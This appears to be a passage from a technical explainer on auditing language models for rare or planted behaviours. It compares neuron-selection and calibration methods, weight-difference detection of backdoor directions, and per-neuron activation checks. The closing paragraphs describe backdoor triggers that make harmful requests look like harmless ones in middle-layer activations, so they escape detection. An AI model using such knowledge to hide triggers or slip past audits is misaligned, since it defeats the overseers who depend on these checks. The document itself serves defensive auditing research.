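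The method still uses 128 text samples to adjust the remaining weights after pruning. Behera and colleagues also tested a version that makes the same adjustment but chooses neurons by their activations. The table compares the two versions with 30 percent of the MLP neurons removed. Perplexity is on WikiText-2, and accuracy is the average over seven commonsense tasks. Each pair lists the result for choosing neurons by weights first, then the result for choosing them by activations.

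| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.70 / 9.04 | 54.4% / 58.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.41 / 7.74 | 53.3% / 56.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.85 / 7.12 | 62.6% / 60.7% |
| OPT-6.7B | 13.99 / 14.02 | 56.2% / 56.4% |
| OPT-2.7B | 15.61 / 15.89 | 52.7% / 52.5% |

Choosing neurons from weights gave lower perplexity in every model, but accuracy was 3 to 4 points worse in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and none of the tests measured rare behaviour. Perplexity was measured on WikiText-2, which is also the method's default source of text for adjusting the weights, so the lower perplexity is weak evidence that the method avoids calibration bias. In the OPT models, which use ReLU, nearly all neurons had similar scores, so the ranking made little difference.

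Unusual weights are also an imperfect guide to what a neuron does. Taking absolute values makes the two ReLU neurons that receive x and −x look identical, even though they are never active on the same input. Simpler scores based on weights can do much worse. When Xu and colleagues removed the 60 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's weights with the smallest absolute values, the model kept 9.5 percent of its performance across the four kinds of task, compared with 40.0 percent for SparseGPT calibrated on C4.

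If the original model is available, an auditor can look at how the weights have changed instead. Yang and colleagues subtracted the original model's public weights from those of a backdoored model and found the main directions of the change. They did the same for a copy of the original model trained briefly on 64 clean examples. Most of the backdoored model's directions nearly matched those of the clean copy, but a few were almost perpendicular to all of them, and removing those few reduced the trigger's success rate to zero in all the main tests. This method needs no example of the trigger, but it finds directions rather than neurons, and those directions alone did not reliably produce the behaviour.

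### Changing the sample

A more varied sample helps with the categories the auditor thinks to include, but not with behaviours nobody has thought of. Even a balanced sample involves trade-offs. In the Llama experiment, the mixed sample kept nearly as much general ability as C4, 59.7 percent compared with 60.7, but it kept only 37.8 percent for mathematics, compared with 52.2 for a sample of mathematics problems.

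Other results are mixed. *NIRVANA* (2025), which describes another pruning method, reports that the quality, diversity and quantity of calibration data did not consistently predict how well pruned models performed. The method instead tries several calibration batches and keeps the one whose pruned model best matches the original's predictions on a fixed set of texts, though that set can also have gaps. For a robot-control model, *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025) replaced 15,000 general calibration states with 3,500 from around the moment the gripper first closed, but the pruned model's success rate rose only from 31.2 to 33.4 percent.

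A sample can miss rare behaviours even when adding more data no longer improves performance. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) found that the pruning method SliceGPT improved sharply between 128 and 512 calibration examples and levelled off beyond 1,024. When Chee and colleagues doubled their ImageNet sample from 5,000 to 10,000 images, accuracy rose only from 68.03 to 68.06 percent. Both results are averages over common inputs, so they would barely change if a larger sample revealed one rare behaviour.

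Comparing the neurons chosen on samples from different sources is more informative. In *GPrune-LLM*, Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ranked MLP neurons by importance and measured how much the ranking changed between samples. The rank correlation was 0.98 for two samples from the same source, but fell to 0.62 between WikiText-2 and the Penn Treebank, two standard text collections. Some neurons kept almost the same rank, while others moved a long way. An auditor who only resampled the same source would therefore greatly overestimate how stable the list is.

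*GPrune-LLM* removes more of the neurons with unstable ranks, to produce a model that works well on many kinds of text. An auditor might instead read these neurons first, since they may respond to something specific to one source. The auditor would still miss neurons that are inactive in both samples.

Reweighting makes selected tokens count for more. In the table, multiplying the row for "arsenic" by 4 is enough to make pivoted QR pick neuron 4 first. *GPrune-LLM* describes FANG, a pruning method that similarly gives more weight to the tokens most relevant to each group of neurons. The one-in-a-million neuron's single token would need a weight of about 51 to make the neuron's column as long as an average one.

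The auditor also has to know which tokens to reweight. They could use row selection to find unusual tokens in a larger collection of text, but the rare neuron accounts for only about 0.7 percent of the squared activations on the token that activates it. If nothing else about that token is unusual, row selection is unlikely to choose it.

### Checking new tokens one at a time

Once the neurons and coefficients are fixed, an auditor can apply them to new text and look for tokens whose activations they reconstruct badly. The total error for each token is too crude a measure. If the chosen neurons capture 90 percent of the squared activations, a typical token has a total squared error of about 1,434. The rare neuron adds 100 when it becomes active, an increase of 7 percent that could easily pass for normal variation. The errors of individual neurons make this obvious, because a typical neuron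 has an error of about 0.3 and the rare one has an error of 10.

In a simpler check that needs no reconstruction, the auditor records each neuron's largest and smallest activations in the calibration set, then flags any new token on which a neuron's activation falls far outside that range. This check stores only two numbers per neuron, so it can cover far more text than the selection can. A collection of 10 billion tokens would contain about 10,000 that activate the rare neuron.

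False alarms limit how sensitive the check can be. A million new tokens produce about 459 billion activations across Llama's 458,752 neurons. If one activation in a billion crossed the threshold by chance, the auditor would have about 460 cases to review, which would take about 28 hours at 3.6 minutes each.

These checks still require text that produces the behaviour, and ordinary text may never contain a planted trigger. Li and colleagues instead search for inputs that make a model comply with harmful requests. The triggers they found looked nothing like the original ones but worked about as well. For this kind of search, the auditor must know what kind of bad behaviour to look for. Li and colleagues also found that adding a trigger made the middle-layer activations for harmful requests more like those for harmless ones, so an input that sets off a backdoor may not look unusual in the layer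 as a whole.
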